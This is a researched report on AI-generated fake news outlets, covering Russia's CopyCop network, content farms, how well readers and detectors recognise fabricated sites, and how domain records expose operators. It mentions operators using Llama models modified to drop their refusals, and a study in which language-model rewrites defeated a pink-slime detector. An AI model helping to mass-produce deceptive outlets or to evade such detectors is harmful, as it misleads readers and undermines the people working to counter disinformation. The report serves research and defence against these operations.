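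The operators probably gained more from AI text looking original than from the labour it saved, since copying and pasting already took almost no work. After the switch to AI, a suspicious reader could no longer trace a sentence to its source by pasting it into a search engine.

Most of the articles served only to make the site look like a real news outlet. DC Weekly helped to spread just over a dozen invented stories, including one, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. If about one article in a thousand was planted, spot checks like those in the earlier example would almost never find a planted one.

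### CopyCop's stock of unused sites

The operation continued after it was exposed. By May 2024 John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff, was running more than 160 fake news sites largely by himself from an apartment full of servers, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 3. Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 staff in 2016 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Comparing the two overstates the labor saved, because the agency's staff also ran social media groups and invented personas, while most of Dougan's articles reworded other people's.

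The operation expanded again in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts over 300 new sites between January and September, 94 of them aimed at Germany and 141 posing as French outlets. According to Euronews (2025), the French sites put alarming headlines on genuine reports that AI had reworked. Other sites posed as a fact-checking organisation called Truefact and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. Recorded Future, a security company, judges it very likely that Dougan runs the sites with support from Russia's military intelligence agency (the GRU) and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. The European Union imposed sanctions on Dougan in December 2025. He denies any link to the Russian government.

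The operators set up domains in batches, then leave the sites dormant or let software post reworded news until they need somewhere to put an invented story. Of 35 American-themed sites from January 2025, only six had carried such a story or been mentioned on social media by September. The other 29 had published ordinary news for nearly eight months. Waiting costs the operator almost nothing and gives each site an archive.

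By then the operators were probably running language models on their own servers. Recorded Future identifies two likely candidates, both versions of Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3 that other people had modified to stop refusing requests. Dougan complained at a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that Western models were biased against Russian views. A script visible in his interview with French television called a program for running models locally. An operator who runs models this way no longer depends on an AI company that could close his account.

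Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and several sites published the model's confused replies. One article included a statement that the model could not visit external websites and would rely on what it knew up to January 2023. An "exclusive" about Russian plans for a large attack on Ukraine ended with a note on the aims of the rewrite. The models were small even for their time, so better ones may make fewer such mistakes. The operators were also careless in ways unrelated to AI. Some Truefact sites still bore the name The World Times, the sample title in their website template.

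In November 2026 hackers published material from Dougan's computers. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the material confirms that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed his work. In 2022 and 2023 an associate whom earlier reports place in a GRU unit regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the sites. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), a longer account in German, reports that the material includes a simulation of the program Dougan wrote to mass-distribute AI-assisted articles. CORRECTIV, the German newsroom that published both articles, received the data from an anonymous source who said it was incomplete. Its journalists checked samples against other records, and one person confirmed having sent an email that appeared in the data.

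Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, draws on the same messages and reports that Dougan received virtually no money for his work and was complaining about his meagre earnings by 2026. For a residence application in 2022, he had to borrow about $840 to make his bank balance look large enough. His low pay doesn't show what the whole operation cost, since it also needed forged documents, videos and people to spread them.

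### How planted stories reach an audience

Most of the sites had few readers of their own. Some of Dougan's lasted only weeks and got little or no attention, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The planted stories that did spread did so mostly on social media, where the websites gave posts something to link to.

One example is a false story about the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. On November 26, 2025, an imitation of the Daily Express, a British newspaper, claimed that he had injured an airport worker while flying his private plane and had promised compensation to keep it quiet. The article included a video of the supposed worker and carried the byline of a real journalist who had not written it. A manager at the airport said that the incident never happened and that the airport had no such employee. *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European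 Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026) reports that the story had 7.8 million views on X and Telegram within four days, from only 1,410 posts.

Until mid-2025 the operation put its stories on invented local outlets, but since July 2025 it has repeatedly used clones of real ones, as it did with the copied newspaper. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of this tactic against the West grew by 850% in a year. Huet and colleagues' figures for false claims about France and Germany allow a rough test of whether a familiar name attracts more readers.

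| | False claims | Views on X | Views per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 12 | 97 million | 8.1 million |
| July–December 2025 | 18 | 147 million | 8.2 million |

The average barely changed, which suggests that the stories' reach depended more on the accounts that shared them than on the outlet they seemed to come from. This is weak evidence, because a few very popular claims can dominate an average and the operation may not have used a clone every time. The view counts also don't show how many people read an article or believed it.

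That reach costs money. Hock reports the campaign relies on a network of influencers, and a French official quoted in *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* said the campaign had switched from bots to paying co-operating accounts for each click. A state-backed operator with a budget can therefore buy an audience for one story even if none of its outlets has regular readers.

### Commercial farms

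Most operators are after advertising income or search rankings. NewsGuard (2026) reported 3,006 AI content farms in March 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, and said that 300 to 500 new ones were appearing each month. It linked 358 of the 3,006, or about 12%, to Storm-1516. By July the total was 3,749, according to Jordaan, an increase of fewer than 200 a month. The count includes only sites that NewsGuard has found and confirmed, so either growth had slowed or NewsGuard was adding sites more slowly than they appeared. NewsGuard also sells the list to advertisers, which gives it a reason to stress the scale of the problem.

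Political and commercial farms can help each other. A content farm called CitizenWatchReport published a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated it without anyone needing to plant it on a site Russia controlled, and large American social media accounts then spread it further.

Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French site Next, has found far more farms by concentrating on French. His list grew from about 75 in May 2024 to 1,000 in February 2025 and more than 15,000 by July 2026. Some of the rise must come from better searching, since fact-checkers at the newspaper Libération had started helping him.

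Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 operators, mostly one-person or very small companies, had launched more than 75% of the sites. That makes an average of at least 37 sites each, but the distribution is very uneven. About 100 operators run more than 20 sites each, and some run more than 100. He also mentioned networks of over 10,000 sites that link to one another to improve their search rankings. If one operator owns that many French sites, a single business produced most of the French total. Counting operators would give a better idea of how many people are involved than counting sites, and counting visitors would give a better idea of the sites' effect.

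The French audience figures are much larger than Chapin's. Médiamétrie, which measures media use in France, found that the 250 AI-generated sites recommended most often drew 15 to 16 million visitors in a month. By April 2026 the figure was 23 million. The main reason was Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, which showed the sites to people who had not searched for them. The sites Manach tracked succeeded in this feed even though Chapin's had failed in ordinary search, so automated systems do not always recognise a fake outlet. Two of the operators Manach tracked made more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site.

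Established companies also invent journalists. Manach said that on some sites belonging to one of France's three main internet media groups, half the listed journalists did not exist. The group had recently announced plans to cut 40% of its staff. All of those sites would have passed a check for whether a real company owned them.

### Newsrooms that disclose their use of AI

Some AI newsrooms, such as Prism News, tell readers what they are. A publication that says software writes its articles, names its real owner and invents no staff is not a fabricated outlet, even if it publishes hundreds of articles a day. NewsGuard similarly counts a site as an AI content farm only if the site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content and an average reader would think human writers produced it.

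NewsGuard is less consistent about editing. Its definition in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that a site has little human oversight. The company's announcement five days earlier left that condition out. A site whose editors carefully check machine-written articles but never mention the software would therefore be a content farm only under the announcement's definition.

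An operator can reasonably argue that a clear label ends the deception, but a label does not answer the objections of publishers whose work feeds such sites. Peter Schorsch, who runs Florida Politics, complained that several sites were rewording his articles without permission and that their software sometimes downloaded so many pages that his own readers could not reach his site. A labelled site could still do both. It could also hide a sponsor, as pink slime sites do, while disclosing its use of AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether a newsroom must gather facts as well as arrange them. Kelly McBride of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that sites like the Standard have "zero value to the public". Her criticism would be weaker against an AI newsroom that worked from court records or council minutes nobody else was reading.

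A site that discloses its use of AI is probably telling the truth, because admitting it does little to help a site pass as a human newsroom. Readers can't infer anything from a missing label, since honest newspapers that don't use AI and content farms full of AI-generated text both lack one. Manach said that the EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content and that none of the sites on his list was open about using it.

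### What became cheap and what did not

Some of these savings predate generative AI. Templates had already made web design cheap, and operators could always steal photographs. AI removed most of the remaining work of making a site look staffed and busy, but it has done much less to reduce the cost of anything that depends on other people's cooperation.

| What an outlet needs | Cost to a fabricator now | Evidence or limit |
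|---|---|---|
| Article text | Almost nothing | DC Weekly's output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level |
| Translation | Almost nothing | CopyCop added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025 |
| Faces | Almost nothing | The South Florida Standard had a portrait for its invented editor |
| Biographies | Almost nothing | The text is easy, but the Standard's staff had almost no history elsewhere |
| Archive | Almost nothing per article | Software can fill it quickly, but cannot give the site readers who remember it from years ago |
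| Design | Very little, as before AI | Some Truefact sites still carried their template's sample title |
| Audience | High, unless a platform supplies it | Chapin reported about 13 visitors a page, and Storm-1516 pays accounts to spread its stories |
| Links from others | High for links from independent sites | Operators of link farms can only link their own sites to one another cheaply |
| People who answer the door | At least one person's time for each outlet | The Standard's administrators answered emails but would not give their names |

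## Can readers or text detectors recognise a fabricated outlet?

The things readers notice first about a new site, such as its name, design and number of stories, are now the easiest for an operator to supply. Most experiments on how readers judge fabricated outlets used older-style pink slime sites with missing bylines and repetitive stories, so the results probably overstate how well people would recognise sites made with today's software.

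### First impressions

Peterson, Darr and colleagues, in *Can Americans’ trust in local news be trusted?*, found in survey experiments that people trusted unfamiliar outlets more when the name contained a local cue. Darr (2023), in *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, showed respondents the same headline labelled as coming from a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. Respondents rated the fake website as credible as the real station, and the fake newspaper as less credible than either. Metric Media may therefore have gained little from giving its sites newspaper-like names. But the study tested only labels on a headline, and a whole website gives readers more to judge.

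Kevin DeLuca, the Yale political scientist who commented on the Florida sites, led a study that showed participants both traditional news sites and algorithmically produced ones, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert*. Some participants received a tip sheet with advice to check bylines and look for information about the site. Of those without the tip sheet, 46% preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41% of those who had it.

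People used the cues on the tip sheet, but most of those who would have preferred the algorithmic site apparently still did. The share preferring it fell from 46% to 41%, a net change of about one in nine. The magazine suggests that convenience, familiarity and agreement with a reader's existing beliefs often outweigh concerns about authenticity, and that pink slime sites may also appeal because they carry fewer intrusive ads. Preferring such a site is not necessarily a mistake, since a reader can notice that it has no reporters and still find it more pleasant to use, but the operator gains an audience either way. The cues on the tip sheet have also become easier to fake. The South Florida Standard would have passed a quick check for bylines and staff information.

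### Six days with a pink slime site

In June 2021 the Tow Center (2022) asked 90 readers to each use one of 73 sites from Metric Media and related networks for six days and keep a diary. It told them only that it was studying "emerging local news websites". More than a third of the readers liked their site at first, often because it looked clean and had no paywall. By the end, more than two-thirds of all the readers had a negative opinion. About a dozen noticed political bias at the start, and roughly a third reported a conservative bias by the end.

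This suggests that people can see through a poor imitation if they keep returning to it. However, their most common complaint was that the site had little new or relevant content. The networks had sharply reduced their output after the 2020 election, and the researchers had to exclude sites that had published nothing for a week. An operator using AI can easily avoid that problem by publishing new stories every day. Someone who follows a link from social media may also see a site only once.

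Some readers took the automated stories as a good sign, assuming that articles full of figures must be neutral or that a site with so many stories must have plenty of staff. Most did not look up the owner until the researchers asked them to, and many of those who looked found nothing or only a company name. None of the readers who considered their site trustworthy, fair and unbiased said that the missing information changed their opinion. The sample was not meant to represent the public, so its proportions are only a rough guide.

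Knowing the area does not reliably help either. A few of the Tow Center's readers spotted place names that no local would use. But *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), which tested people on single articles about South Africa, found that South Africans judged true stories more accurately than other participants and fake ones less accurately. They were more inclined to believe both. People who often read news about the country also tended to make fewer errors on true stories and more on fakes.

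### A half-hour lesson

Training can produce a much larger change than a tip sheet, at least for a short time. In *Digital Pink Slime*, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis, Lepird (2024) tested 23 people from the defence community, most of them American. They judged 16 social media posts, took a 31-minute lesson on pink slime, then judged 16 more. Each set included four posts from pink slime sites and four from real local news outlets.

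| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Pink slime: correctly said no local reporter wrote it | 21% | 86% |
| Local news: correctly said a local reporter wrote it | 74% | 65% |
| Distrust of pink slime (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Distrust of local news (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Before the lesson, participants trusted pink slime almost as much as real local news and were fairly confident in their ratings. Afterwards they distrusted pink slime. Their trust in real outlets fell from 74% to 65%, which could easily be chance in such a small group, though the study cannot rule out a real loss.

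Even a small drop in recognising real news would matter, because most people see far more real local news than pink slime. On these figures, if someone saw 2,000 real local posts and 100 pink slime ones, the lesson would help her catch 65 more of the pink slime posts but make her fail to recognise 180 more of the real ones.

Lepird warns against generalising from 23 people. The participants were also unusually careful, since they clicked on about two-thirds of the links even before the lesson, whereas earlier research found that 59% of links shared on Twitter were never clicked. The study had no untrained group taking the same two tests, and no later test to show whether the improvement lasted.

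### Lateral reading

Part of the lesson taught lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about its publisher or its claims. Researchers developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* explains that traditional checklists instead tell readers to study the page itself for signs such as accuracy and authority. That works poorly for a fabricated outlet, because the operator wrote everything on the page.

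Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources. They measured the benefit as

g = (average score with training − average score without) / standard deviation of scores

The overall effect of training was 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effect of the four methods compared. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.33) to a large positive one (1.17).

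The benefit may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* randomly assigned 2,666 German adults to learn lateral reading about news outlets, learn to search for evidence about a claim, or receive neither lesson. Both lessons brought small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the trained groups and the untrained one. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) likewise reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on 459 Swedish upper secondary students.

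People also have to use the method. In an experiment described in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, participants saw a pop-up about lateral reading and click restraint (looking over the search results before choosing one). Only 20% used either technique when they did not know the source, and 6.7% when they trusted it. A rating or provenance label beside the story would at least save readers the search.

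The 6.7% figure is especially worrying in the case of cloned outlets and old titles under new owners, which rely on trust readers already have. Even a reader who checks may get the wrong answer. Someone who sees the imitation Daily Express and searches for "Daily Express" will learn that it is a real British newspaper, but to detect the clone she also has to compare web addresses. A search for the Ashland Daily Tidings would similarly have turned up a newspaper founded in 1876. Lateral reading works best against invented outlets that somebody has already investigated, such as Metric Media's sites, which the Tow Center had investigated.

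### When the other pages are unreliable too

Searching online can even make people more likely to believe a false story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with recently published news articles, which professional fact-checkers assessed at the same time, for *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In the first, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, an increase from about 30% to 36%.

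In the second experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed in the other direction. The researchers repeated this with new participants three to six months after the articles appeared, once fact-checkers had time to respond, and found almost the same overall effect.

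In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results. The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality pages. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, search topics with little reliable information. Unreliable publishers can fill these voids by repeating one another's stories, and may use unusual phrases that lead readers to search for those exact words.

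These experiments don't show that lateral reading backfires, because participants were checking whether an article was true, whereas lateral reading often means looking up the outlet. The German study found no sign that it did. But an operator can also fill the search results for an outlet's name. CopyCop has already created a supposed fact-checking organisation, and Drew Chapin's business was to influence what people found when they searched for his clients. An operator with 300 sites could make them all quote and praise one another at almost no cost. A reader who counts how many pages agree would then be counting one operator's work many times. One article from an independent newsroom would be better evidence, but only if the reader already knows that the newsroom is independent.

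A search that finds no outside coverage is also hard to interpret. A search for a newsroom in its first year may return only its own website, and so may a search for an outlet invented last week. A reader who rejects every outlet without outside coverage will avoid many fakes but will also reject honest new outlets.

### How many people visit these sites

Very few people seem to have visited the older American pink slime sites. Ryan Moore of Stanford University and his colleagues studied American adults' web browsing in the months around the 2020 election. According to the Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023), 3.7% visited a pink slime site, compared with 36.4% who visited a local news site and 39.1% who visited a known misinformation site. The person who read the most pink slime opened ten articles. Nobody in the study read the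 automated stories on subjects such as petrol prices, though these made up well over half of the sites' output.

In *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues used newer and much larger data, from millions of people who browsed with Microsoft Edge in August and September 2021. Pink slime sites received almost no traffic. Like Moore's team, they found no sign that people without a local newspaper were more likely to visit these sites. This weakens the common argument that pink slime fills the gap when a newspaper closes. However, the data came from desktop computers, whose users tend to be older, and from months without a national election.

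Both studies offer limited evidence about current AI content farms, because their browsing data are older than ChatGPT and researchers can count visits only to sites they already know about. The French sites that did well in Google Discover show that a platform can give fabricated outlets a large audience.

A site with low traffic can still do harm. In May 2022 West Cook News, a Metric Media site near Chicago, falsely reported that a high school was introducing race-based grading. The school denied it, but the story spread on social media and through national conservative outlets. People who saw it there would not be counted in the site's traffic. Penny Muse Abernathy, who studies local news at Northwestern University, told the Local News Initiative that pink slime sites exist to produce something provocative enough to spread on social media. Nikki Usher, a communication scholar at the University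 of San Diego, replied that such successes are rare.

Both can be right, because a typical pink slime site probably has almost no influence while a few stories have a great deal. Traffic figures help estimate how many people regularly rely on these sites, but not how widely a single story spreads. They also left out the printed papers that Metric Media was mailing to homes in 2022.

### Can software recognise the writing?

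Software can check every article on a site, which no reader would do. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) tested this using *NELA-PS* (Horne and Gruppi, 2024), a collection of more than 7.9 million articles from 1,093 pink slime outlets. The researchers took a random sample of 40,000 articles and removed near-duplicates, which eliminated about three-quarters of the sample but only about a tenth of a comparison set from real local outlets. This left 9,473 pink slime articles and 10,000 local ones.

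The pink slime articles were shorter, averaging 9 sentences against 23, and used a narrower vocabulary. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to distinguish the two kinds. They kept each group of similar pink slime articles entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so that BERT could not succeed just by recognising a template from the training data.

BERT achieved an F1 score of about 89%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged articles that really are pink slime, with recall, the share of pink slime articles that the detector flags:

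F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 pink slime articles and 1,000 local ones. If it catches 890 of the pink slime articles and wrongly flags 110 of the local ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 89%. That may be good enough to choose sites for a person to investigate, but not for automatic blocking, because it would block about one in nine local articles.

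The researchers then asked other language models to rewrite the pink slime articles to be longer and neutral in tone, with more varied words, more complex sentences and fewer adjectives. Rewrites by small, freely downloadable models reduced BERT's F1 to between 61% and 69%. Rewrites by two inexpensive commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, reduced it to 48% and 50%, about what random guessing would achieve.

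The local articles had not changed, so the detector was missing more pink slime rather than raising more false alarms. In the example above, an F1 of 48% means it catches only about 350 of the 1,000 pink slime articles instead of 890. Both commercial models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so an operator could probably evade the detector more often today.

Retraining BERT on rewritten articles brought its score on them back to about 75%, but lowered its score on the original pink slime by three points. Including some of the original articles in the retraining to limit that loss reduced it to one point, with a score of 74% on the rewritten articles. But an operator can change models or instructions in minutes, while the people running the detector have to notice the change, collect new examples and retrain.

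The main problem is that writing style gives clues to how an article was produced but little information about who published it, and better training would not solve this. Real newspapers once bought short, automated items from Journatic, and a small honest newsroom might publish similar ones from public records. A detector could flag these while passing a fabricated outlet that steals well-written stories. Detectors of AI text have the same weakness. They would fail a newsroom that openly uses AI, and they would often have passed DC Weekly while it was still copying human writers word for word.

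Looking for falsehoods doesn't help much either. Shahriar and colleagues ran three fake-news detectors on the pink slime articles. None of the detectors flagged 60% of the articles, and all three flagged only 7%. The researchers did not check the facts, so this doesn't show that the other articles were true. But if a fabricated outlet copies an accurate story word for word from a real newsroom, any detector that uses only the text must give both versions the same score.

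## What can domain registration reveal or prevent?

A fake news site needs a web address, even if its stories are copied, and someone has to buy that address. The purchase leaves records with several companies, and anyone can look up some of these records. They often show that one operator runs a group of sites, but they rarely identify the operator.

### From purchase to publication

Suppose someone invents a newspaper called the Mapleton Herald. She buys a domain name from a registrar, a company that sells domain names to the public. As the registrant, she gives the company her name, postal address, email address and phone number. The registrar enters the domain name with the registry, the organisation that runs the ending (.com or .news, for example). She then rents a server, sets up the nameservers that direct browsers to it, and gets a certificate so that browsers can encrypt the connection.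 Software handles most of this, so she can start publishing within minutes.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, writes the contracts for generic endings such as .com and .news. Country registries set most of the rules for their own endings. Under ICANN's contract, the registrar has to confirm that the buyer's email address or phone number works, but not that the buyer gave their real name.

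| Company | What it usually holds | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Contact details, payments, login records and the customer's other domains | The registrar's name |
| Registry | The domain's registrar, dates and nameservers, sometimes contact details | All of these except most contact details |
| Hosting company | The customer's account, payments and files | The server's address, unless another service hides it |
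| Certificate issuer | The domain names on each certificate | Those names and the date of issue |

The registrar's payment and login records are probably the best evidence of who is behind a site, because they are harder to fake than a postal address. Outside researchers can't see them, and the police usually need a legal order to get them.

### What the public lookup hides

For decades anyone could look up a domain's owner through WHOIS. RDAP, a newer system that returns the same kind of record in a standard format, has replaced it for generic endings. Before 2018 the record usually included a name and an email address, and investigators could search for other domains registered with the same details. Then the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and registrars began to hide contact details, including those of many people outside the EU. Cybercrime Information Center's *Related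 Work* lists a study of how this information disappeared from public view and how its loss made cybercrime harder to investigate.

Customers can also use a proxy service, which registers the domain in its own name and forwards messages to them. Some registrars include a privacy service at no charge. A hidden registrant is therefore very weak evidence that an outlet is fake. A reporter who runs a one-person news site from home has a good reason to keep her address out of a public database, and she may not have chosen to hide it.

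An investigator can ask the registrar for the domain owner's hidden details, but the registrar decides whether the reason is good enough. Even if the registrar discloses them, the details may be false.

### The clues that remain

The lookup still gives the creation date, the registrar and the nameservers. Registries of generic endings also release zone files, which list the domain names in use under each ending. According to CircleID's *How CZDS Zone Data Helps Detect Domain Abuse*, investigators can use the daily files to spot suspicious new names, find related ones and watch for names that expire.

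A site's certificates also leave a public record, because the main browsers reject a certificate unless its issuer has entered it in logs that anyone can search. The logs show when a site was being set up, sometimes before it has published anything, and may show several of an operator's domain names on one certificate. An operator can hide a site's subdomains with a wildcard certificate, which covers them all without listing them.

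Operators who want many sites usually buy the names together. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, ICANN researchers Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues tested whether such batches show up in public data. They took 16.6 million generic domain names from January to March 2025 and grouped them by registrar and nameservers. Within each group, they put names in the same batch if they were registered no more than five seconds apart.

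The method grouped 42% of all new names into batches. Keeping only batches of 10 to 1,000 names whose spelling suggested a connection reduced the share to 16%. One registrar compared a sample with its customer accounts and found that every batch of 10 or more belonged to a single customer. The method therefore seems good at finding common ownership, though only one registrar checked it.

This method is much worse at finding wrongdoing. From the study's figures, about 1.4% of all the new names later appeared on a list of phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, compared with about 2.1% of names in the filtered batches. Names in batches were therefore about 50% more likely to be listed, but some 98% of them were never reported for phishing. Businesses also buy names in bulk, as might a newspaper group with a site for each town.

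The spelling filter could also miss a network of fake newspapers. It splits each name into overlapping sequences of three letters and calculates

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sequences in two names. J is the share of all their sequences that both names contain, and the filter looks for an average of at least 0.3. Two of CopyCop's names, fldaily and capitalcitydaily, share three sequences out of 16, so J is 0.19. Two others, usatimes and wval, share none. A second test, based on features such as length and the proportion of digits, might still catch them, but the researchers designed it mainly for names that software generates.

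### CopyCop's registrations

CopyCop's operators registered all 35 of their American-themed sites on January 29, 2025. Recorded Future found them in April. Most were behind Cloudflare, a service that relays traffic to a website, so a normal lookup returned Cloudflare's address instead of the server's. But scanning companies regularly contact servers across the internet and save the responses, which can reveal a server that Cloudflare is hiding. Recorded Future concluded that all 35 sites were almost certainly on one server.

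That server also hosted a site belonging to Truefact, the network's supposed fact-checker. Another Truefact site was on a server in Russia that almost certainly hosted several of John Mark Dougan's personal projects. These links connected the American "newspapers" to Dougan without requiring his name in their public registration records. The Tow Center had used much the same method, along with analytics identifiers, to investigate Metric Media.

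The operators took a little more care with the 141 French sites they registered between February and June 2025. Recorded Future found that they had used at least 43 throwaway email addresses from Gmail, Proton Mail and Zoho Mail. If those addresses cover all the sites, each was used for about three on average, so finding one address would lead to only a few sites. Using a new address for every site would have cost almost nothing and removed this link between them. A throwaway address also passes ICANN's test, since the buyer can read messages sent to it.

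From March 2025 the operators also published copies of some French sites at addresses that combined two of their own domains, such as actualitespourtous.fr.expressactus.fr. If the registry suspended the first domain, the copy would survive under the second. But the copies also made the network easier to map, because they appeared in the certificate logs, where anyone who searched for one domain could find the other.

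A domain's age helps catch some of these sites but not others. The operators registered tvfrance2.fr, a clone of the French public broadcaster France Télévisions, on July 22, 2025, and published a false story there two days later. A two-day-old domain is obviously suspicious for a national broadcaster. It is less suspicious for an invented local paper, which is supposed to be new, and CopyCop often lets such a site age before using it.

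Software can apply these clues quickly, but usually only after someone has identified one bad site. In October 2026 ICANN published a study of domain names that had appeared on security blocklists in September 2025. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* reports that public data connected 56.4% of them to at least one other domain, but would have exposed only 4.6% before the blocklists did. The delay was partly due to slow data. According to Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*, many registries sent ICANN their records only once a week, and the researchers estimated that delivery within 30 minutes would raise the 4.6% to 10%. The study covered phishing and malicious software, and nobody keeps a comparable daily feed of fake newspapers that software could start from.

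### Why ICANN's rules leave out false news

Since April 5, 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act promptly when they have good evidence of DNS abuse. ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025) defines DNS abuse as malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, phishing, pharming (redirecting people to a fraudulent site) and spam that delivers any of these. The definition does not cover a website that publishes false stories but does none of these things.

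The omission was deliberate. Registrars and registries proposed the changes. ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* records an agreement at the outset that the changes would not cover website content or access to registration data. The law firm Dreyfus (2026) explains that ICANN's job is to coordinate the naming system, not to regulate what people publish. CircleID adds that a narrow definition helps protect lawful speech from overreach.

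The rules therefore cover a fake Daily Express site that phishes for readers' passwords, but not one that publishes a lie about the German chancellor. Extending them to false news would be hard. A registrar would have to decide which news was false, and could respond only by suspending the whole domain, which would take down every page and email address that depends on it. Governments would soon complain about real newspapers as well.

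Registrars can still suspend a fake outlet for breaking their terms of service or for giving false contact details, and the second ground doesn't require them to judge the news. But outsiders can't see the contact details to challenge them, and registrars have little reason to check them. DomainTools' *How Russian Disinformation Campaigns Exploit Domain Registrars and AI* points to registrars' very thin profit margins and high volumes. A few minutes of an employee's time could cost more than the profit on a $10 domain.

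ICANN is considering requiring registrars to check a customer's other domains when one is involved in DNS abuse. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* describes broad support for the idea and a common worry that weak connections between domains could lead registrars to suspend innocent sites. One commenter, Fatima Cambronero, argued that a connection should be enough to start an investigation but not to prove that the second domain was abusive.

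Such a rule would assign the checking to the registrar, the one company that can see accounts and payments. It would be well suited to finding networks of fake newspapers, but a fake newspaper alone would not trigger a check. A registrar would look through CopyCop's account only if one of the sites was also involved in phishing or another listed abuse.

### Europe's rule on checking buyers

The EU has gone further in requiring registrants to be identified. Article 28 of its NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, requires registries, registrars, resellers and proxy services to keep accurate records of each registrant's name, email address and phone number, and to publish their verification procedures. They must also publish details that are not personal data, such as a company's name, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours.

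How much this achieves depends on what countries count as verification. The directive's introductory text says companies should verify at least one means of contact. By that standard, all 43 of CopyCop's throwaway addresses could pass. A stricter country might require an identity document, which would make each new false identity harder to create. But a network could still register hundreds of domains under one real person willing to lend his identity.

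The directive also does not guarantee access for journalists. Its term "legitimate access seekers" clearly covers the police but leaves much to national law.

EU countries were supposed to adopt the directive by October 17, 2024, and most missed the deadline. In May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of the 27 that they had still not reported full adoption. Germany, one of the 19, brought its law into force that December. Because countries write their own versions, an operator can choose the least demanding registrar, or one that largely ignores EU law.

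Denmark's experience suggests that stricter identity checks can reduce abuse of a country's own domain. Its registry began verifying identities before NIS2 and reported a sharp fall in suspected counterfeit shops under .dk. However, the sellers could have moved to other top-level domains, and the makers of fake newspapers could do the same unless they badly needed a .dk address.

### Cloned outlets and the Doppelganger seizure

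To copy a real newspaper's site, an operator needs an address that looks like the newspaper's. DomainTools, a company that studies domain records, describes two common tricks. Typosquatting uses a small misspelling, as in bbcnewz.com. A homoglyph attack replaces a Latin letter with a nearly identical one from another alphabet, such as Cyrillic. Daniel Schwalbe of DomainTools says the resulting address is practically indistinguishable from the real one in the address bar, though browsers now display many mixed-alphabet names as code beginning with "xn--". A simpler method is to keep the newspaper's name and change the domain ending.

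The Russian campaign known as Doppelganger cloned the websites of The Washington Post, Fox News, Le Monde and Der Spiegel, among others. On September 4, 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that it was seizing 32 of the campaign's domains, which included both clones and invented outlets. Visitors to a seized address would find a government notice instead of the site.

The department relied on trademark law, because the clones used other companies' names, and on money-laundering law, because the operators had paid for domains from abroad to support people under US sanctions. It did not argue that false news was illegal. The trademark argument applies to any clone, but not to an invented outlet that copies nobody's name. The money-laundering argument would probably not apply to a domestic operator without sanctioned backers.

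The operators registered replacement addresses, and the campaign continued. Registering 32 names at $10 each would cost $320, while the seizure had required a long government investigation and a court order. But the accompanying affidavit also made public internal documents about the campaign's planning, which gave researchers and journalists much better evidence of who was behind the sites than any domain record could.

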